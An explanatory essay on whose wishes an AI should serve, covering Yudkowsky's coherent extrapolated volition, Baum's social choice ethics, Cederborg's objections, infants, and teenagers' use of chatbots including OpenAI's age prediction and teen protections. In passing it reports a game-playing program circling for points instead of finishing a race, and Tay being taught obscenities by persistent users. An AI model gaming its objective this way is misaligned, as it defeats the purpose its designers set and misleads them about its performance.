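# Defining an individual and a separate agent when an AI is told to serve people's wishes

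## Wishes as the goal of an AI system

Value specification is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research concerned with what goals an AI system should have, as distinct from how engineers give it those goals. A popular answer is that the system should do what people want. A designer who builds a system on that answer has to specify which beings count as people, where one person ends and the next begins, and which of a person's wishes are really theirs when the wishes conflict. For most purposes these questions are easy, since an adult who asks for coffee is plainly one person with one wish. They are hard for infants, people with dementia, patients who cannot communicate, conjoined twins and software that anyone can copy.

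"What people want" also has several readings, which Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. A system could follow instructions literally. King Midas's wish was granted this way, and everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, a program playing the racing game CoastRunners kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. A system could instead follow the intention behind the instruction, the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, or the preferences the person would have if they were rational and informed. Gabriel adds two goals that need not be wishes, moral values and a person's objective interests. An early and very ambitious version of the informed-preference reading dates from 2004. It is a useful place to start because its author wrote the procedure out in steps, so readers can see where each step takes for granted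 who the person is.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) looked for a goal that one could safely give to a machine far more intelligent than its makers. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

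Yudkowsky gives four ways to describe Fred's mistake in choosing box A when the diamond is in box B: (1) he will be disappointed when he opens the box, (2) he will later wish he had chosen differently, (3) he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and only guessed that it was box A, and (4) he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. Box B is the right choice under all four descriptions, so there is no need to choose between them. But they rely on different versions of Fred. The disappointment and regret belong to Fred a minute later, the description of what he wants belongs to Fred as he chooses, and the better-informed choice belongs to a hypothetical Fred who never exists. The case is easy because these are all so obviously the same person.

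Yudkowsky did not want people to treat their friends this way often. Humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering "for their own good", so if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thought a very powerful machine needed different precautions, because if it warns Fred that a wish is fatal and then grants it, it has still killed him.

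### Extrapolating a volition

In harder cases, somebody has to work out the volition. Yudkowsky calls a procedure for doing so a *dynamic*. It combines what the AI knows about Fred (perhaps a complete readout of his brain) with its other knowledge, such as where the diamond is, and returns an account of what Fred wants. Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't guarantee that this account is right, since the same label could apply to a procedure that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and then decoded the waving of the leaves.

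Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a dynamic work out what people would want under four changes, and that an AI then act on what humanity's volitions agree about. The first change is that people *knew more*, as in the example of Fred and the boxes. The second is that they *thought faster*. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, with another week's thought, see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky includes thinking better, as well as thinking for longer, in this change.

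The procedure next makes people *more the people they wished they were*, which requires choosing between one person's conflicting desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that will probably grow stronger over time. If Fred had less hatred in him, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Most readers will agree, but the hatred was Fred's too, and the procedure excludes it because another part of Fred disowns it. A companion rule first asks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, but one still has to know which Fred is answering.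 Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page by Yudkowsky on a website that explains AI alignment, acknowledges that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

Last, the extrapolation assumes that people *grew up farther together*. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell, partly because people shape one another and partly because he hoped their company would make them nicer. As a result, nobody can compute Fred's volition from Fred alone, because what he would want depends on who else is in the calculation.

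Three further quantities describe how well an extrapolation has gone. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things no one can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you were given one but would complain if you were refused one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree with it. At medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

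*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's volitions, where those volitions have little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula. If one simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority's preference would have to be more than six times as strong to win, since 60 × 1 = 10 × 6.

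He also wanted the AI to give refusals more weight than requests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

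Yudkowsky meant all of this as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure good enough to find out what procedure humanity would prefer, which might then replace the first one entirely. Within two days of writing, he decided that the rules on coherence and influence might make the first procedure too hard to replace, and made them optional. The 60-against-10 case is therefore best read as an illustration of what he meant by agreement, not as a rule he had committed to for the machine.

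### How the proposal stands

Yudkowsky later heavily qualified the idea. The Arbital page recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align a system on complicated targets, and says that a first advanced AI should do some limited task instead. In a note added in 2023, he discussed one way of combining volitions, in which people bargain and, if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a problem with this method. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to build a Hell for everyone else, and Hell is a hundred times as bad as Heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would build Heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the remaining 99%, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand practically everything in exchange for agreeing. Yudkowsky accepted this objection to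 the lottery and added that CEV probably was never a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try to implement.

No system implements coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum groups CEV with other approaches that derive an AI's values from the combined values of a society. He calls this family social choice ethics and reports that working systems of this kind are uncommon and used mainly for research.

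Several recent papers bring up CEV to contrast it with their own approach. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that the framing is very useful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV has no test of correctness until someone solves the entire extrapolation problem. It proposes instead a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no one's volition may override.

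Gabriel's simpler readings drop the extrapolation but still need an individual, because the instructions or behaviour must be somebody's. Seth Baum treats even an assistant with a single user as a case of social choice, one in which only one individual has standing. The question of standing is clearer for a car that learns how to drive from its passengers, because driving fast suits them while driving efficiently suits nearly everyone else. One study that Baum cites found a 13% difference in energy efficiency per mile depending on how engineers program the vehicle. Whoever built that car decided whose wishes counted, perhaps without noticing. Kevin Baum (not a co-author of Seth Baum's papers here) and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values implicitly or indirectly.

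### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, names three choices that face anyone who builds a system to follow a group's views. *Standing* is whose views go in. *Measurement* is how the system finds out what each of them holds. *Aggregation* is how it turns many views into one. In symbols, the system acts on

F(m(1), m(2), …, m(n))

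where standing fixes the list from 1 to n, m is the method of measurement and F the rule of aggregation. The individual is already there in the numbering. Before anyone can choose an F, somebody must have decided what gets a number, what gets only one, and how much of what goes on in and around a body m should read.

With standing, the difficulty people notice is who is in. Baum goes through violent criminals, children, animals, future generations and AI systems, and finds that the choice can change the result enormously, though he thinks that leaving out children may not matter hugely as long as their parents have standing. (CEV starts from the humans now alive.)

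Combining people's wishes requires deciding what counts as one individual. Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself whenever someone interacted with it, so in effect it counted messages, and a small group of persistent users taught it obscenities that many people did not want. Baum thinks "one individual, one vote" might have done better, but that rule requires a count of individuals, and the count can change the outcome. In a puzzle that Condorcet described in 1785, X ranks three options A, B, C; Y ranks them B, C, A; and Z ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it has no favourite. One remedy that Baum discusses is to weigh how strongly each of them feels, which requires comparing strength of feeling between people. If only rankings are used, but X turns out to be two individuals with identical opinions, A beats B by three to one, B beats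 C by three to one, and A ties with C. A is then the only undefeated option, even though no one's ranking has changed.

Anyone measuring an individual's wishes needs to know which wishes are the individual's own. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will drive fast, a car that gives her a questionnaire will save energy, and either result could be taken as her true view. The problem also affects people whose actions match their stated views. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people care about the future compared with the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains do not matter at all. Much of the variation seems to come from the method of asking.

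Idealizing the person is meant to resolve contradictions in their wishes, and perhaps it would resolve some. Baum's counterexample is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out, which he presumably did not want before he thought about it. A designer would have to decide whether Benatar's volition is that conclusion or the common-sense view he gave up. One philosopher is weak evidence of how reflection affects people in general, and Baum allows that nobody may yet know whether such cases are typical.

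Baum argues that the designer can't leave all three choices to the machine, because any process that reconsiders them has to start from some answer to them. When countries first gave women the vote, for example, men voted on it. Yudkowsky would reply that the first answer need not be the last, since the initial dynamic can rewrite itself. He grants the rest of the point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They still differ on how far a bad start can correct itself. A being that the first procedure leaves out, or counts as one individual with its neighbour, has no say in the revision and depends on those included wanting to fix the mistake.

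### Being open to harm and having a say

A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong or harm in its own right, whether or not it can form or state wishes about the matter. A *source of volition* is a being whose wishes a system can consult. Baum's closest term for the latter is "moral subject", an individual that holds ethical values. Most adults are both moral patients and sources of volition, so the two are easy to confuse.

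Philosophers have long had reasons to separate moral status from abilities such as self-consciousness and practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains why people with cognitive disabilities became test cases in these debates. If many human beings lack those abilities, and it is still wrong to experiment on them, then lacking the abilities cannot by itself justify experiments on animals. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to protect beings that could never answer questions about the future.

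Whether to count a being's interests is therefore a separate decision from whether to give it a vote. A system that serves only volitions will protect a six-month-old infant only as far as someone else wants it to. A system that gives every moral patient a vote needs a way to determine what each vote is. Baum notes that it could observe the behaviour of a cow or a frog, or scan its brain, though interpreting the results would be a major challenge. Where such methods fail or cannot be used, as with people not yet born, he thinks the only alternative may be a proxy who describes what the other being would want. Gabriel's interest-based goal avoids inventing wishes, but the designer must still specify whose interests count and what is good for them. An AI system could turn out to be the opposite of the infant, because designers might be able to infer its ethical views from its source code, as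 Baum suggests, without learning whether anything can harm it.

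## Infants and the choice between individual and collective volition

A designer who does not want an infant's fate to depend on other people's wishes could try to extrapolate the infant's own volition from a six-month-old mind. Yudkowsky discusses this case in the 2004 paper while answering the objection that combining everyone's volitions risks a tyranny of the majority, and that the AI should instead give each person their own wish. Part of his answer is that somebody would first have to define what an individual is. His hard cases are infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease.

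### The super-infant

Yudkowsky makes this argument in only a few sentences, so some of the steps here are inferred. A six-month-old wants to be fed, held and amused. An AI that extrapolates this mind alone would work out what the infant would want with more knowledge and faster thought, using at each stage only what is already in the infant's mind. Adults expect the infant to learn to talk and eventually to become one of them, but Yudkowsky attributes this expectation to genes and human parents, not to the infant's psychology at six months. Nothing in the calculation therefore directs the infant toward human adulthood, and it may instead become what he calls a super-infant, with enormous abilities built on an infant's drives. Most people would want to rescue an infant from that outcome, but the infant's own volition might be too simple to include a wish for rescue.

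He makes the same point about brain damage and Alzheimer's disease, although a person with Alzheimer's, unlike an infant, has had decades of adult wishes.

The paper's full phrase is "autistic super-infants", and a few lines later it groups "infants and autistics" as minds that a believer in individual rights might put in private universes. That grouping is wrong because autism is not a stage before adulthood, and many autistic adults can tell a designer what they want, including whether they want anyone to change them. Yudkowsky seems to use "autistic" to mean "cut off from other people", which is a stereotype. The argument works just as well without the word, because the argument depends on a mind with no view at all about growing up, and being autistic does not give anyone such a mind.

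A more serious weakness is that Yudkowsky counts the genes that build an adult brain as outside the infant, even though they are in the infant's own cells. He does this because he identifies the individual with a state of mind. Elsewhere he describes extrapolation as giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, or seeing what their opinions would be "after growing up for fifty years". Fifty years of ordinary growing up would turn a six-month-old into a middle-aged adult. A super-infant appears only if the designer copies the mind and leaves out the body's program of development. Yudkowsky also cites no research on what infants want. If an infant wants its parents' company, satisfying that want usually leads it to become rather like them.

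The earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes a more hopeful view of childhood. In its account, children start with simple rules of thumb for choosing between moral beliefs, and later use them to choose more complex rules. They drift toward consistency and lack of bias, at first without thinking about it. Yudkowsky hoped that an ideal AI could likewise outgrow its programmers' mistakes. The 2004 argument, however, begins earlier in life, with a mind that may not have any rules of thumb to start from.

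### What to do with such a mind

Yudkowsky did not think the right answer was obvious. He thought the people of the thirty-second century might let super-infants go their own way, since far stranger minds might exist by then. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable starting states and require every mind outside it to grow into one before making its own choices. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old first, much as families and the law expect now. Whether an adult could later choose to become six again was, he thought, a separate question. He proposed letting the joint volition of the population decide, rather than building either answer into the machine.

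Asking which outcome the infant would later endorse does not help much, although the same test worked for Fred and the boxes. An infant who grows up will probably be glad that someone raised it, but a super-infant might be just as glad that nobody did.

Diverting infants from becoming human seemed to Yudkowsky "like following philosophy off a cliff". But he objected to individual volition mainly because it settles the matter before anyone has considered it. A procedure that serves each individual separately gives weight to things outside the infant only if something in the infant's extrapolated volition requires it.

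### The one-way argument

This complaint is part of a more general argument about which procedure to start with. In an individual procedure, each person's volition governs that person's own share of the world. No one's share includes the rules that specify who counts as an individual, what each individual controls, and what happens when their wishes collide. No volition can change these rules, so any mistake the programmers made in them is permanent. In a collective procedure, all the volitions go into one decision, which can replace these rules or even the rule for aggregating volitions. Yudkowsky concludes that a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but an individual procedure can never become collective. He says he would recommend starting with individuals if an individual procedure could become collective but a collective one could not become individual.

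The argument is weaker than it looks as a claim about cooperation, because adults living under an individual procedure could still agree to pool their shares and set up something like a parliament for those who joined. They could not change R for someone who refused, or for a being that R had left out, so the argument is much stronger as a claim about who counts. If R treats a six-month-old as a complete individual, its parents cannot change that, and the infant does not wish to change it.

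If the programmers added a rule that R changes whenever everyone agrees, even near-universal support would probably not be enough to change it. There were about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. If each of them independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the expected number of refusals would be six, and the chance of none would be about e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. Yudkowsky made his own rules on coherence optional for a similar reason, because people who start with a rule of compromise have to compromise on how to get rid of it. Unanimity also fails here because an infant cannot agree to anything, so someone would have to agree on its behalf.

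But a collective procedure can take irreversible steps too. In Yudkowsky's worst case, only 20% of people turn out to be nice when extrapolated. The other 80% could vote to exclude them, and the excluded 20% would then have no votes with which to get back in. Or the 80% could permit anyone with enough computing power to create innocent beings and torture them, since this would disadvantage only the few voters who care about fairness. Yudkowsky calls this kind of outcome "a real possibility" but refuses to rule it out in advance, because he thinks tinkering is more likely to exclude something good by mistake.

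The one-way argument therefore shows only that starting with a collective procedure leaves more options open at first. The majority may still close them. Yudkowsky says that if he is wrong about infants, the majority will correct him "with no harm done". That is true if extrapolated humanity recognizes the mistake before the AI acts on it. If infants have a right that most people would never recognize, nobody will correct the mistake.

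### Whether the parents are already included

The super-infant argument leaves out one of CEV's four changes, which is to extrapolate people as if they had grown up farther together. An infant would predictably grow up with its parents, so a procedure that includes this change would predict the infant's upbringing and the resulting adult, and would not produce a super-infant.

An individualist could use the same idea by extrapolating each person along with their likely upbringing and then giving each person their own result. The one-way argument would still count against this mixed procedure, but the super-infant objection would not, because it applies only to extrapolating infants in isolation.

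Bringing in the parents creates other difficulties, though. An infant might be equally likely to be adopted by either of two families, with a 90% chance of growing up religious in one and a 10% chance in the other. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its adult view of religion is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even though each upbringing has a fairly predictable result. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to leave options open when there is this much spread. For the infant, that means waiting until one of the families has raised it.

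Fred can say whether he wants his hatred to count in his volition, but an infant cannot say whether it wants its upbringing to count. Consulting the adult it would become is circular, because doing so assumes that the infant should develop into that adult. The paper also allows CEV to exclude social influences that are not worth extrapolating, such as trashy television. Someone other than the infant has to judge whether a particular upbringing should be excluded too.

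The collective procedure mostly lets other people decide for the infant. It does not find out what the infant wants in any sense based on the infant's present mind. Yudkowsky is fairly open about this. He calls parents and children a dangerous exception to his rule about accepting a friend's decision. He also expects most extrapolated people to accept that people can sometimes affect one another without consent.

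He does offer some reassurance about the people deciding. They would be extrapolated adults, who might recognize what is wrong with their own habits. His list of practices that later generations could regard as crimes, for example, includes sending children to school. He also expected direct voting to replace extrapolation once people had grown wise enough, so an infant who grew up could eventually vote, though a super-infant might never qualify.

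CEV counts young children among the living humans whose volitions it extrapolates, but this may give them little influence over what happens to them. Yudkowsky explains that the procedure aims to extrapolate the volition of a population, and that many details of individual minds may only add to the spread. It might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal without predicting any one of them well. That is reasonable for a question that affects everyone equally, but less reassuring for the question of what to do with infants, whose volitions are among the hardest to predict.

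Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubts that adults' volitions would converge either. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which published Yudkowsky's paper.) He argues that any prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky also mocks designs that judge people's wishes by their smiles, which he thinks would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky relies on his own system to notice when people scream. This criticism is a little unfair, because "scream" is probably shorthand for any strong objection.

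Hibbard proposes instead that an AI recognize human happiness and unhappiness, combine them across everyone, and give extra weight to unhappiness and to the future. He wants it to keep interacting with people rather than compute a final volition in advance. This partly suits infants, because a six-month-old can show happiness and unhappiness by smiling and crying long before it has opinions. But the approach doesn't determine what the infant should grow into, since a super-infant might also be happy for a very long time.

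### A libertarian objection

Many people will feel that some things are wrong to do to a person whatever the majority thinks. Christian Rovner, a reader whose questions Yudkowsky printed in the paper, was uncomfortable that CEV could let 80% of humanity exclude the rest. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it, and that if most of extrapolated humanity does not share the belief, the majority may win. When he asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him, Rovner answered that it should have power over the minority themselves, but not over him.

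Yudkowsky pointed out that this is already an individual procedure, which someone would have to choose for everybody. When Rovner said that libertarians do not impose their will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, and that the one-way argument does not excuse him. He had once been a libertarian who would rule out even the smallest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure. He would not write a bill of rights into the first procedure, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

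His reply succeeds against someone who is certain about the right scheme for everyone, but it treats two kinds of imposition as equal when Rovner has a reason to distinguish them. Stopping people from controlling others intrudes on them less than their control would intrude on the others. For two adults, Rovner's version seems better.

The principle of giving people power over themselves helps much less with an infant, because it assumes that everyone already agrees where one person's affairs end. People could disagree about whether parents who raise their child to be human are exercising their own freedom or interfering with the child's. If a libertarian gives the infant power over itself, some procedure has to be used to decide on its behalf, and a procedure that considers the infant in isolation may produce a super-infant. Giving that power to the parents instead lets them control another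 person without consent.

Yudkowsky's last safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, who might look at the predicted outcome before anyone starts the AI and answer only yes or no. He imagines this judge looking at "weeping and bereft parents", reading wise philosophical justifications for what happened to their children, and having to decide whether to shut the AI down, so what happens to infants would depend on one adult's reaction.

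### Whether humanity wants anything

All of this assumes that a population has a volition for an AI to find. Thomas Cederborg, whose objection to the bargaining lottery Yudkowsky accepted, denies this in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. A person already has wants before being extrapolated, but extrapolating humanity starts with billions of people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements. To get a single will out of them, a designer must first choose a rule for settling disagreements, and different reasonable-sounding rules produce groups that want completely different things.

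Cederborg illustrates the difference between extrapolating an individual and extrapolating a group by imagining an extrapolation that changes nothing. The result for Fred is Fred, who still wants a diamond, but there is no result for humanity, because nobody has specified how to combine the people. If an extrapolation goes wrong, Fred can object to the bad version of himself, but humanity can't, because it doesn't exist apart from the rule chosen for combining people. An outcome that helps a group also may not be good for its members, just as helping Gregg upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind, if he wants that, will kill all his cells.

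Infants fall between the two sides of this contrast. An extrapolation that changes nothing leaves a six-month-old who wants milk, so the infant already has wants. But it has no view about how anyone should extrapolate it and cannot object to becoming a super-infant. In that respect it is more like Cederborg's population than like Fred.

Adults are not perfectly unified either. *The self-unalignment problem* models a person as several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What this person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce. Fred's hatred of Steve is an example of this ambiguity. Fred's brain already has some way of settling conflicts between his parts, and a designer can start from it, but humanity has no agreed equivalent.

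In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, a mailing-list message sent soon after the paper, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that CEV is meant to work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, and that what it would want is only a special case. This change of wording does not remove Cederborg's problem. A group such as a jury can make decisions without having a mind of its own, but it needs a rule about how many votes convict. The 2004 paper also accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, though whether the wishes count as coherent depends on how the designer measures agreement.

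Yudkowsky thought that the programmers could fairly try about three definitions before giving up. He counted this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. Cederborg argues that this figure is far too low, because the programmers had already picked those three definitions from a very large number of reasonable-sounding ones.

Cederborg wants each person to have real influence over which preferences *about that person* an AI adopts. This can conflict with doing what a group wants. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants him to stop enjoying it, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any principle about autonomy. An AI that gave Dave this influence would leave him alone, so it could not also do what the group wants.

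Giving everyone a veto would go too far. In the discussion below the post, Cederborg considers a rule that the AI may act only if nobody would prefer having no AI. One fanatic who cannot accept an AI that spares heretics and one heretic who objects to punishment would be enough to block every action. A commenter estimated a 20% chance that such people would leave no acceptable action. Infants could produce the same deadlock if one parent would rather have no AI than lose a child to super-infancy, and one believer in individual rights would rather have no AI than one that holds the child back.

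In comments on an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposed a weaker rule. An AI would count a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. For an adult, the second condition would settle many cases. A six-month-old cannot approve of anything, so its parents' wish that it grow up would count only if it shows concern for the infant's well-being, which it very probably does. But someone who wants to leave the infant free to become a super-infant may be just as sincerely concerned, and the rule would then count both preferences.

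## Children and teenagers who use chatbots

Unlike a six-month-old, a 15-year-old can say what she wants, argue for it and object when someone overrules her. Parents, doctors and judges have usually decided case by case how much a child's wishes should count, but chatbot companies now decide this for millions of accounts at once, often without knowing how old the user is.

Maya, an imaginary 15-year-old, asks a chatbot for help with a gory chapter of a horror story and for a crash diet plan. She has written horror stories for three years, but she picked up the idea of the diet last week. She can give sensible-sounding reasons for both requests.

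### A fixed age or a test of understanding

The simplest rule is a fixed age. In most countries people gain nearly all the legal powers of an adult at 18, without being assessed first. The rule is easy to apply and predictable, and it protects teenagers from officials who mistake disagreement for immaturity. But it misclassifies many individuals. Baines (2015), in *Making Medical Decisions for Children*, points out that people develop gradually from a fertilised egg into an adult, so dividing them into children and adults imposes a sharp boundary on a continuous process. The abilities of the two groups also overlap a good deal.

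Since 1985, English law has used a test of understanding to decide whether a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment. A government circular had told doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could give contraceptive advice and treatment to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare this unlawful. She lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Scarman, one of the majority, wrote that parents lose the right to decide about treatment once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what the doctor proposes. Doctors and lawyers now call such a child *Gillick competent*.

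The standard is demanding. For contraception, Scarman expected a girl to understand the moral and family questions and the emotional risks as well as the medical facts. Lord Fraser added conditions that don't depend on her understanding, including that the doctor has tried and failed to persuade her to tell her parents, and believes that her best interests require the treatment. Under his conditions, even a girl who understands everything gets the treatment she asks for only if a doctor thinks it is good for her.

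A child's competence, like an adult's, is specific to each decision, so a child may understand enough to agree to stitches but not to join a drug trial. Baines notes that a child might even be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, because refusing can have much graver consequences. Critics reply that agreement means little from someone who isn't allowed to refuse. English judges have still overruled refusals. In 1992, for example, the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to move a 16-year-old with anorexia to a specialist unit against her will.

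The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) takes a more gradual approach. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding a child, as long as the guidance fits the child's *evolving capacities*. Article 12 gives any child who can form a view the right to express it on matters that affect her, and requires adults to give that view due weight for her age and maturity. In Baum's terms, a child has standing as soon as she has a view, and her maturity affects only how much the view counts in aggregation. The Convention doesn't specify how to calculate this weight or at what age the child's view becomes decisive.

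Maya would probably pass a test of understanding for her horror chapter but might fail one for her diet. A chatbot would have trouble testing her, though, because she could copy the right answers from another chatbot. A doctor can ask a girl to explain the risks in her own words and watch how she answers.

### Why a child's choice might count for less

Both kinds of rule assume that a child's choice deserves less weight than an adult's, and philosophers disagree about why. In a passage that Baines quotes, Tamar Schapiro's article *What Is a Child?* (1999) describes treating someone like a child as acting as though she were not fully in charge of her own life and choices. Schapiro thinks this can be appropriate because a child does not yet have a settled will. Adults and young children both have conflicting impulses, but a young child does not yet have a point of view that she regards as hers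 and from which she can decide between them. She has to develop that point of view herself, partly by trying out characters in play, and adults should help her do it.

Fred's hatred of Steve was an easy case because Fred had a fairly stable idea of who he wanted to be, so he could disown the hatred. On Schapiro's account, a four-year-old who hates her brother at breakfast and adores him at lunch has no such idea, so there may be no fact about which feeling is really hers.

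Maya is harder to place because her writing looks like her own, but the diet could easily be her friends' idea or something from a video. She has kept up the writing for three years, and she probably rejects suggestions that don't suit her style. So Schapiro's account gives a reason to defer to Maya about the chapter but not about the diet. But plenty of 40-year-olds also follow one plan after another that they got from other people, and they still get to decide what they eat. If the justification for overruling a person is that their will is unsettled, age is only a rough guide to when it applies.

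In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argues that some rights belong to a child as the adult she will become, and that other people must hold them in trust until then. A baby can't walk, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk later. Similarly, parents can violate a child's right to choose a career years before she is able to choose one. Feinberg discusses a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and asks whether so little schooling would leave the children fewer lives to choose from.

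For Maya, this account gives almost no reason to refuse the gory chapter, because reading it closes off none of her possible futures. It gives a strong reason to refuse the diet, even if she fully understands the risk, because an eating disorder can do permanent damage. But no one can keep every future open. A girl who practises the violin for six hours a day is giving up other lives she might have led, and most people don't think her parents should stop her.

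Feinberg also saw a circularity here, similar to the one with the infant. The parents hold these rights for an adult they will partly create, so they can't use her wishes to decide how to raise her. He answered that even small children have inclinations of their own and take a growing part in shaping themselves. This answer is good for a 15-year-old but much weaker for the mind that might become a super-infant.

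Schapiro and Feinberg agree about both of Maya's requests, though for different reasons. They would probably disagree if she had wanted for years to leave school and join a strict religious community. Schapiro's account would count heavily in favour of the wish because it would be her own, while Feinberg's would count heavily against it because it would close off many of her future options.

### How chatbot companies treat minors

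OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in the Model Spec, the company's written rules and expectations for how its models should behave. The principles commit OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging support from people offline, being open about what to expect, and treating teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published three months earlier, had ranked teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

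Teenagers have had their own version of ChatGPT since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system predicts that they are under 18. The trade publication Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classes this system as *age inference*, which guesses age from behaviour, rather than *age estimation*, which uses things like a face or an email address.

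OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals used to estimate a person's age, including the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use the service, how they use it and how old the account is. The estimate can override a date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change later, so someone may lose the adult version after months of use. An adult can get it back by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

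The teen version reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that encourages unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The model should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and the user sees no advertisements. These rules class Maya's gory chapter and her crash diet together as sensitive material, although both philosophical accounts give reasons to treat them differently. Maya can't leave the teen version by showing that she understands her request well, because every way out that OpenAI describes depends on being, or seeming to be, 18.

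With homework, OpenAI chooses between two things that a teenager may want. If a student asks for a quick answer, the teen version may offer steps and questions instead. OpenAI is betting that she wants to learn algebra more than she wants to finish it, much as Fred wanted the diamond more than box A, though her preference is less obvious than his. Teenagers and parents can both set Study Hours, when this guided mode is on by default. If the student sets them, her own earlier wish limits her later one, but if her mother sets them, the limit comes from another person's wish.

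Only parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports, control voice mode, image generation, saved memories and whether OpenAI trains on the conversations. They can't read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them when it detects a serious danger such as self-harm. This somewhat resembles a doctor's confidentiality after Gillick, except that nobody assesses the child first and the same rules apply to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

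OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a similar compromise for health data. Eligible American teenagers can connect their own medical records, but a linked parent can turn the feature off, and some healthcare providers may require a parent's permission.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it will default to the under-18 version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), also from OpenAI, repeats the promise in softer terms, calling that version "a safer experience".

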